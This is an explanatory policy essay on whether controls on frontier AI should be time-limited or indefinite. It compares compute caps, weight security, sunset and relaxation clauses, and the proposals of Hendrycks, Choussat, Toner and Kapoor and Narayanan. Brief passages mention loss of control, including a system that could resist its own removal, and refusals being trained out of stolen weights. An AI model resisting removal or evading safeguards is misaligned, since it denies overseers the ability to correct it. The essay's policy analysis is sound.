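# Should arms control for advanced AI be temporary or indefinite?

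## What would be controlled, and how a control can be limited in time

In arms control, states agree to limit how they develop, hold or use a dangerous technology. Nonproliferation aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or to private groups. Governments have applied both to nuclear and biological weapons for more than half a century. Since about 2023, some researchers, and more recently some legislators and company heads, have proposed comparable limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Such limits would need a regime, meaning the rules, inspections, penalties and institutions that keep a control in force.

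People who favour a regime for AI disagree about how long it should last. Some want sustained controls that keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. Others expect any control to bring only a short delay, and want societies to use that time to prepare. Some call for halting the most powerful systems indefinitely, and others for a pause of fixed length. Duration matters because broad restrictions hold back the benefits of AI along with its dangers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives this as the reason most proposals include an eventual end to the limits, and adds that the mechanism for ending them has received little attention.

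### What a regime can restrict

Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to run an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Most users never hold the file; they send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. An arms control regime can impose limits at four points in this process.

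One thing a government could control is chips and training compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and people measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A government can limit who buys the chips, as the United States does with its export controls on China, or set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Chips are easier to count than almost anything else in AI because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But a buyer who cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad, so Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants export controls combined with limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

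Rules can also control a model's weights, by requiring the developer to guard them against theft or by forbidding their publication. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A ban on publication also has to cover more than one country to do much good, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

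A developer that keeps a model's weights private can restrict users' access. It can refuse requests about pathogens, check who its customers are, or reserve some abilities for people it has vetted. The developer can tighten or loosen these rules in a day.

Controls could also cover research, including what people may investigate, what they may publish, and how far they may use AI to build better AI. Research is the hardest of the four to police because people can develop ideas without a factory. Amodei has proposed that, for an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next generation of frontier models, except for safety work.

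Because of these differences, what "temporary" means depends on which of the four a regime restricts. A state that lets a chip rule lapse can reinstate it a year later, though buyers will keep the chips they bought in the meantime. Reinstating a rule against publishing weights cannot undo the release of a model whose weights are already public, and the same is true of a published method.

### Two purposes, two kinds of target

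A regime can try to prevent misuse, or it can try to stop states and companies from building systems that nobody can control. Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, and in this debate that mostly means private actors such as terrorists and criminals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism as separate risks, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) traces them to different causes. Misuse depends on the safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the system, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

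The same chip rule can guard against both misuse and uncontrollable systems, but the two purposes differ in whom the rule has to reach. A control against misuse has to reach everyone who might do harm with a given ability, and that group grows as the ability gets cheaper. A control against uncontrollable systems has to bind the few developers with the largest data centres, at least at first, and is needed until somebody knows how to keep such systems under control. States that sign an agreement without settling its purpose will struggle to judge when that purpose has been achieved. Finke similarly argues that to judge whether the risks have been dealt with, signatories must agree on why they limited AI, and that the possible reasons range from human extinction and engineered pandemics to military instability and unemployment.

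Controls can also target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would apply to each new model that is much more capable than its predecessors, and the model that triggers it this year would be unremarkable some years later. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The cost of reaching that level falls over time, so a regime that begins by monitoring a handful of companies may end up having to monitor a great many people.

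Concern about misuse often goes with limits on fixed capabilities, and concern about loss of control with limits on the frontier, but there are exceptions. Finke considers international limits on any system that can copy itself autonomously, do a large fraction of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level without human help. The first two are fixed capabilities that matter mainly for loss of control. Finke thinks such limits might need no exit mechanism, because they would capture the danger itself and not a stand-in for it. But nobody yet has a definition of capability levels that would survive determined attempts to get around it, and Finke favours restrictions that are easier to verify.

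The usual candidate is a cap on training compute, which is neither clearly temporary nor clearly indefinite. The cap stays fixed in FLOP, but the capability it permits keeps rising because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Finke notes that for this reason even a cap below current practice would not stop AI from advancing. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After five years, developers would need 1/32 of the original amount, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would permit capabilities that required 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP when the parties signed.

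### Five forms of duration

A control can relate to time in five ways. The last column of the table probably matters most in practice, since rival states find it hard to agree and inaction is common.

| Form | What ends the control | If the parties do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term that lapses | The date | It ends |
| Fixed term open to renewal | The date, unless the parties extend it | It ends |
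| Term ended by a relaxation condition | A stated test, once the parties accept that events have met it | It continues |
| Unlimited duration with a withdrawal clause | No date; each party can leave after giving notice | It continues |
| Permanent ban | Nothing in the text | It continues |

Both fixed terms rest on a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A date is easy to verify but isn't tied to whether the danger has passed, so Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy. If AI developers are confident that nobody will renew the agreement, they can spend the term preparing for a larger effort afterwards. The chips, methods and plans they accumulate then allow a sudden jump when the term ends, which people in this debate call an overhang. A real chance of renewal makes this stockpiling risky, but it also gives interested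 parties a date around which to organise their lobbying.

Renewable terms can be very short. Amodei's is 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, whereas the strategic arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 had a term of fifteen years.

A relaxation condition is a stated test which, once met, loosens or ends the restrictions. Finke applies the idea to a compute cap. When the condition is met, the agreement moves into its next phase, which has a higher cap. Finke reserves the name "termination condition" for a test that ends the agreement, though raising the cap far enough would have the same effect. In theory this is the most sensible of the five forms, because it ties the end of the control to the reason for it. But somebody has to judge whether the test has been met, and nothing guarantees that it ever will be, so the control could last two years or many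 decades. There is also little precedent for such a condition. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed contains criteria that would void the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

In treaty law, "unlimited duration" means that the text contains no end date. The parties may still expect the treaty to end someday, and they can keep the right to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was of unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. A fixed-term treaty can last longer than an unlimited one if its parties keep renewing it.

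A withdrawal clause lets a party leave an agreement, usually after a notice period and often only if it cites extraordinary events. To decide how long the notice should be, Finke considers an agreement among the NATO states and China. A country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The signatories need to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale is twelve months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau. The recommendation depends on construction times staying the same and on the signatories having no reliable way to foresee or prevent such a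 build-up.

A permanent ban has no end date, no test for lifting it and no exit provision. In domestic law, a later legislature can still repeal it. A treaty can make the ban harder to undo, though not impossible. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which supplies default rules where a treaty is silent, allows the parties to end any treaty at any time if all of them consent. A single state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit provision, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The convention also has a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the most likely trigger would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

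A regime that is harder to leave does not necessarily last longer. Finke worries that a state which feels trapped will break the agreement, particularly if the other members have no technical means of shutting down its data centres. The forms can also be combined. Finke recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, a right of withdrawal, and conditions for relaxing the controls, which a new organisation would draft in the meantime.

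### Where things stand in late 2026

Some of the most visible restraints so far are ones companies have placed on themselves. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would be loosened as safeguards improve, which is a relaxation condition in the terms used above. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards.

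Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. Diario TI reports that Amodei, the company's CEO, presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He does not think self-regulation is enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His outline for legislation would let regulators block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but it gives no values for those thresholds. He prefers this approach to caps on compute. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

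The US government's main step has been voluntary too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general; most other writers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability.) The accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It is not a law, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

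The United States and China announced a standing dialogue on AI in late September, with the next exchange due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' announcements. In each, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions limits. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

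The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced little in writing. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump said that he and Xi Jinping both saw some minimal safeguards as a good thing. When asked what that would mean, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The understanding concerns how armies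 use AI, not how capable AI may become.

Neither the accord nor anything announced from the US–China talks sets a binding limit on AI capabilities. The strictest proposal is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

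## The case for sustained controls against terrorists and criminals

Powerful states would give up less under controls against misuse by private groups than under a cap on AI capabilities, because they could keep building more capable AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for such controls, and proposes that states manage superintelligence much as they managed nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI when the paper came out (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*).

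Their strategy combines nonproliferation with deterrence between great powers and with economic and military competition. They want to stop the spread of AI that could help someone engineer a bioweapon or hack critical infrastructure, but they don't ask states to stop developing advanced AI. They think voluntary industry pauses cannot end the race for it.

### Why threats do not work on everyone

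Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack that degrades the training run or, at the extreme, with a strike on the data centre. A government that expects this may no longer intend to try, even though it is still able to build the system.

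A terrorist group has no large data centre to lose, and it may not care about retaliation. If threats cannot deter the group, states have to limit what it can do. The authors therefore treat nonproliferation as a separate task from deterrence.

The division is not clear-cut. The term "rogue actors" here covers both terrorist groups and small pariah states, which can be deterred because they have territory and governments that want to survive. Criminals can be deterred too, at least when the police can find them. So the argument works best for small, hidden groups that want to kill a great many people. Few such groups exist, but controls against engineered pandemics have to be designed with them in mind.

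Felix Choussat, who has written a series of essays on AI and weapons for the online forum LessWrong, uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to show how AI might help terrorists. The cult spent millions of dollars trying to produce anthrax but grew a vaccine strain that is harmless to humans. It had money and the will to kill but lacked expert advice. An AI model with a virologist's knowledge could have pointed out the mistake.

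### Chips, weights and access

A group that wants such a model could train one, steal one, download a published one, or use one through a company's service. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of security to block these routes.

Compute security is meant to stop rogue actors from training or running a powerful model on their own chips. Governments would need to know reliably where high-end AI chips are. Licensing would come first, requiring sellers to tell the authorities who is buying the chips and where the chips are going. Officials would then monitor shipments, track inventories and warn allies about suspicious orders. After delivery, inspectors could check that the buyer is using the chips as declared. When the chips become obsolete, someone would verify that the owner has taken them out of service and not resold them.

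The paper also proposes upgrading chips' firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, so that chips help report their own location. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold there has not moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. Timing would not reveal who is renting the chip, so inspections and customer checks would still matter.

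Developers have to secure model weights against outside hackers and their own staff, including people who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. Keeping weights from a terrorist group is easier than keeping them from a great power's intelligence service. North Korea complicates this distinction, since it is a pariah state with very capable hackers.

Guarding the weights achieves nothing if the developer then publishes them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want a red line against releasing the weights of any model with expert-level skill in virology. Because this threshold is a fixed level of capability, the rule will bind more developers as models that reach it become cheaper to build.

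AI security covers models that stay on a company's servers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the way DNA manufacturers check whether an order contains part of a known pathogen. Besides using refusals and customer checks, an AI company can filter both questions and answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also want testing for dangerous capabilities to be mandatory, since a company under commercial pressure might otherwise skip it.

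Each of these measures depends on the others. Careful chip tracking does little good if a group can download an equally capable model and run it on ordinary hardware, nor do refusals help much if somebody steals the weights and trains the refusals away. The authors expect the work to continue for as long as the regime does. They call coordinating nonproliferation between countries a "wicked" problem, meaning one that has no clear boundary or final technical fix, and where each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

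### Why start early

The best argument offered for acting before the evidence is complete is that the release of weights is irreversible. Suppose a government is unsure whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. If it delays publication for six months while experts test the model, and then allows it, the public loses six months of benefits. If it allows publication first and the tests then go badly, it can't get the copies back.

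Digital secrets have escaped quickly before. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. Choussat also cites a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use. Hackers stole the agency's method of exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Microsoft had about a month's warning to prepare a fix, but Russian hackers still used the method a few months later in an attack that caused more than $10 billion of damage.

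The fact that publishing a model is irreversible helps more in deciding when to start a control than in deciding how long to keep it. Delaying publication is useful while experts are still testing the model, or while vaccine makers and software companies are using the time to improve defences. It is much less useful once another developer has published a model with the same abilities.

### How long the controls should last

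The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting indefinite controls, and would rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. Her reading is understandable because they model their chip controls on those for fissile material, which governments have kept up for decades and have no plans to end. Their red line on virology also depends on a level of skill and has no expiry date.

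But the expert version of the paper, as revised on 14 April 2025, calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says that it gives society time to become more resilient. The accompanying questions and answers make a similar point. The authors evidently want sustained controls but expect the need for them to fade as defences improve.

In treaty terms, this is closest to unlimited duration. The controls could instead end when a relaxation condition is met, but someone would have to write that condition down, and "resilience" is too vague. A usable test might be whether health agencies can detect a new pathogen within days, or whether manufacturers can produce enough vaccine within weeks, and governments would have to agree on the numbers. Without a test, officials will tend to keep a control in place, because they would be blamed for lifting it too early. Toner's reading may therefore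 be a fair prediction of how the regime would work in practice, even though it misstates the authors' aim.

Separating the restrictions on particular abilities from the institutions that enforce them resolves part of the disagreement, because the restrictions could be temporary while the institutions continue indefinitely. For example, a ban on publishing expert virology models could end once defences against pandemics are good enough. By then the most advanced models may have some other dangerous ability that nobody has prepared for, and governments would want the same inspectors and chip records to deal with it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not put it this way, but temporary restrictions enforced by lasting institutions seem the most likely result of their proposals.

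### Proliferation as the default

Choussat is more pessimistic about what extra time can achieve. He thinks powerful AI will spread unless governments actively prevent it, because models of a given ability get cheaper to train and finished models are easy to steal, and these two problems reinforce each other. The first essay in his series, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, warns that this spread would give many more people the means of mass destruction.

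More efficient training methods help everyone, but in different ways. Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 advanced chips, and a new method cuts this to 100. Many groups that could not afford to train the model now can. A developer that already owns 1,000 chips can use the other 900 to train something more capable. Large developers will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first and, for a while, be the only ones who have it. In Choussat's view, governments can use this period to find out how dangerous the ability is and decide what to do.

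Theft can cut the period short. Choussat imagines a start-up in 2035 that raises $110 million to train an AI biologist for drug discovery. It obeys the law, hires security consultants and trains its staff. Hackers trick an executive into giving up a password, copy the weights and sell them. The buyers resell them, and eventually one of them posts the model online, where anyone with a few high-end consumer chips can run it. The government learns of the theft quickly but can do almost nothing. The scenario assumes that training costs fall about as far as Choussat predicts. Even if he has the date wrong, security would get harder as more companies train such models, because a government might be able to secure three companies to a military standard but probably not three hundred.

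This leads him to a stricter view of which controls can last. Export controls on China work until China can make comparable chips, and secrecy about training methods works until researchers elsewhere have the same idea. He draws a similar lesson from cryptography, where governments lost control as computing became cheap. In his view, withholding one's own technology only delays others, and a permanent solution has to include a way to stop those who refuse to cooperate.

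Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the delay to build resilience. Choussat doubts that resilience will be enough, because he expects AI to favour attackers in important areas even after defenders have adopted it. If he is right, controls will always be needed, and the delay is mainly useful for setting up lasting enforcement. How long controls against terrorists should last therefore depends largely on whether defence can catch up with attack. Someone who expects defence to catch up within ten years can support the same chip rules and red line as Choussat but still want them to end.

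### Whether rival powers would enforce them together

Any lasting control would need at least the United States and China, since either could supply what the other withholds. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two rivals have a common interest here, because terrorists with a pandemic weapon would threaten both, wherever the AI model they used came from. A similar fear led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate during the Cold War to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. For this to work, each government only has to trust that the other wants to survive, and neither has to give up its own AI programme.

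Choussat would take the cooperation further. He rules out a unilateral US promise not to build superintelligence, but can imagine a US–Chinese coalition that denies it to everybody else, for example by monopolising the supply chain for AI hardware. He points out that the Soviet Union was further from the United States, in ideology and in trade, than China is today, and that President George H. W. Bush kept up secret contacts with Chinese leaders after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, despite opposition from the public and his own party. He worries most about speed, because governments may not understand the danger in time, or may give in to lobbying by the chip maker Nvidia.

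Choussat oversimplifies the nuclear precedent when he says the Non-Proliferation Treaty functions only because its members are willing and able to bomb the enrichment plants of countries that break the rules. The treaty authorises no such attacks, and most of its day-to-day enforcement consists of inspections and diplomatic pressure. Force has played some part, though. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* counts military confrontation among the heavy burdens of nuclear nonproliferation, and adds that enforcement was feasible because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, so Choussat's coalition would need to control their production.

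The common interest is real, but a working regime would require agreement on more than that. China has been winning friends abroad with open-weight models, and a red line would limit how capable those models could become. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so Chinese officials may suspect that a global system for tracking chips is aimed at them. The two governments would also have to agree on which countries count as pariahs, and China is North Korea's main ally. The coalition would be asking countries outside it to accept a permanent disadvantage in a critically important technology in return for protection from terrorists.

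Choussat expects that once AI shows abilities that matter for national security, governments will find it hard to leave them in private hands. So far governments have mostly left them there, and the September accord in the United States is voluntary. The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents could help after a theft or an attack, but neither government has publicly proposed jointly restricting the release of dangerous weights.

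## The case for a short delay followed by adaptation

Helen Toner shares most of the fears behind the case for sustained controls. She works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In her 2025 essay, she agrees with nearly all of the usual argument for nonproliferation. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and those skills could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Terrorist groups exist, so somebody will try. Societies can't reliably stop such attacks today, and a single one might kill thousands or millions of people.

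She disagrees that the only way to manage this danger is a strict regime to keep people from accessing the models. She thinks such a regime would fail and would do a lot of damage to people's freedom. She isn't against tracking chips, guarding weights or building safeguards into models, and she accepts that a government has few other tools for preventing access indefinitely. But she thinks preventing access is the wrong goal, especially for longer than a couple of years.

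### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

Toner's main reason is that a given capability quickly gets cheaper, even while the most advanced models cost more to train each year. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

A made-up example shows how little a one-off control changes. Suppose a model that could guide a novice costs $100 million to train at first, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A group with $1 million can afford it after about 4.2 years. If chip controls double the group's costs, it waits about seven and a half months longer. To keep the group out for good, the government would have to triple the group's costs every year. If the weights were stolen or published, the wait would end much sooner.

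Toner makes the same point by imagining that nuclear technology keeps improving, so that each year a small bomb needs less uranium and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, inspectors can watch the large stocks of uranium and the advanced enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land comes under suspicion. In *Helen Toner*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she pictures international inspectors turning up at a farmhouse because the owner has a couple of acres. The inspections become more invasive and less effective every year, since there are always more people and materials to check.

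The thought experiment leaves out the other things an attacker needs. A would-be bioterrorist with a capable model still needs DNA, equipment and practical skill, which may not get cheaper as fast as AI does. This helps Toner's case, because it gives governments something to watch besides the models.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what a regime could control. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain. Chips don't fully qualify, because smugglers already move them and export controls give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. The controls therefore give governments a limited period of time, and governments have to decide how to use it. The article also argues that even an old nuclear bomb transforms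 a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. That seems right for competition between states but not for terrorism. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen stays just as dangerous when better models appear, unless defences have improved.

Some nonproliferation researchers also have doubts. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that cheap open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have made nuclear-style safeguards insufficient. Someone who runs a model on local hardware leaves nothing for an inspector to detect. They suggest taxing AI developers according to how much their models add to the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and spending some of the money on monitoring. Such a tax could continue indefinitely without anyone having to keep a capability scarce. But it would do nothing about copies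 that people have already downloaded, and a developer could avoid it by moving to a country without one.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner proposes treating the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when a dangerous ability appears at the frontier, or earlier if researchers can clearly forecast it, and ends when the ability is widely available. During this period, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The preparations don't have to involve AI, and can include stockpiling protective equipment and teaching power grid operators what to expect. Toner thinks many open-source advocates argue that controls would be draconian and ineffective but don't go on to say how to deal with the danger.

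Much of this idea appeared earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's account, companies and governments can change what AI systems can do or who has access to them, or they can adapt by taking the systems and their spread as given and trying to reduce the harm that follows. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. The paper also anticipates Toner's distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets, and suggests that rules aimed at the frontier may remain more feasible.

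In their framework, a developer creates a new capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can help at any point after the capability has spread. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open the files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what the thief is selling.

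Bernardi and colleagues want societies to be resilient, which they define as being able to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. This is more demanding than building a particular set of defences, because the next dangerous capability may call for different ones. In their example of smoking, societies took decades to act after the harms were widely understood. A buffer of a couple of years would require governments to move many times faster.

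Anthropic tried something close to Toner's approach in April 2026, when it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The company withheld the model from general release and shared its capabilities with defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, writes that on an optimistic reading, the six-month lag between private and open models could then give defenders time to prepare, but that much depends on who counts as a defender.

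Critics thought even this restriction went too far. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that focusing on keeping bad actors out gives a few companies more power over AI and distracts from strengthening infrastructure. A buffer is useful only if people act on the warning, and early results give some support to the worry about infrastructure. According to Aspen Digital, Mythos and similar models made it faster to find vulnerabilities, but organisations did not fix them any faster.

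### Making the buffer longer

One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay wide release. Toner supports the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, and she doesn't mind if people call this nonproliferation. The other way is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. AI companies have begun uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a bioweapon. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to start preparing.

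She repeated the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin says took place on 25 September 2025. She also distinguished this threat from the threat of experts using AI to design more sophisticated weapons. Each capability therefore has its own buffer, and one buffer can be well under way before another begins.

A forecast that gives a year's earlier warning adds as much time to prepare as delaying release by a year, and nobody has to give up access to anything. But governments have to believe a forecast before they will spend money on it, and they often wait for a demonstration. Delaying release adds time even when nobody in government is paying attention, although that time may then go to waste.

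Toner doesn't describe her proposal in treaty terms, but a release delay looks most like a restriction with a fixed term. A relaxation condition would make less sense, because the capability will spread whether or not the defences are ready. Delays could still overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every year and each calls for a two-year delay, two delays will be in force at any time. Companies and governments would then need a permanent system for deciding what to hold back, as they probably would under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals.

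Toner suspects that many people who advocate nonproliferation want roughly what she wants. When she questions them, they often turn out to favour delaying open releases by a year or two, preventing China from stealing American models and giving defenders a head start. Many are at least as worried about an AI takeover as about misuse, and she thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Other people then think they are demanding permanent controls, and respond to that.

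### What the argument does not cover

Toner applies her argument only to fixed capabilities, not to the frontier. Export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many countries or companies can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model. Similarly, she doubts that the location and security features Hendrycks and colleagues want to build into chips would stop terrorists, but she thinks these features might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Someone could accept her whole case against indefinite nonproliferation and still support a long-lasting cap on the most advanced systems.

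She also excludes loss of control. People have a lot of experience with new technologies that put powerful tools into bad hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work. Bernardi and colleagues do include loss of control, but they have in mind a gradual version in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make them better or more cheaply, until nobody can oversee the results. The paper suggests limiting automation in high-stakes decisions, requiring human oversight, and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers. These measures would work only if people noticed the problem and could still act, so they wouldn't help much against a system that could resist its own removal.

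Even for misuse, Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, during an economic or geopolitical crisis. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. On The Cognitive Revolution, she said that attackers are likely to move first in any case, because a disaffected teenager can try a new model immediately, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to update very old code. She therefore expects the transition to be dangerous even if AI eventually helps defenders more, but she doesn't expect the danger to be permanent.

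Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, raised a more serious problem. He said many people turn to nonproliferation because they doubt that good defences against engineered pandemics exist. If the defences prove too difficult, people might look back and decide that nonproliferation was the only option. Toner replied that nonproliferation won't work, however much people need it to. She also thinks people exaggerate how inevitable severe attacks are. Some frightening ideas have circulated for years, such as making a bomb from things on sale past airport security, and as far as she knows, nobody has acted on them. The police watch terrorist groups, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and the main chatbots refuse to help.

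Toner's reply doesn't fully answer Wiblin, because a control that eventually fails can still be valuable while it lasts. Suppose that no defence is possible and that wide access brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. A three-year delay would then avoid a risk of almost 6%, even if nobody used the time to prepare. To reject such a control, Toner also needs her other claim, that controls strict enough to keep working would be too invasive to accept.

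### The objection to extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, develop that claim in the essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They are responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They acknowledge that this slowness doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first.

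The Knight Institute essay gives three criteria for how extraordinary an intervention is:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that the government expects but that nobody has yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as AI companies and their ordinary users.
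- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without meeting all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild. They call chip export controls modest but not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

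The criteria, when applied to the proposals in the previous section, bear as much on how to adopt a control as on whether to have one. A ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would be precautionary and would fall on developers who haven't hurt anybody. If a legislature passed it after open debate, it would not bypass normal government. The same ban imposed by emergency order would meet all three criteria. An article in Lawfare on licensing AI models similarly concedes that some form of government review is probably necessary, but argues that an arbitrary process with obscure rules and contested legal authority is unlikely to make AI reliably safer.

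The criteria don't neatly separate resilience from restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, and both measures burden innocent people because of attacks that might happen. These measures differ from restrictions on AI models mainly in scale, since far fewer people order synthetic DNA than use AI models.

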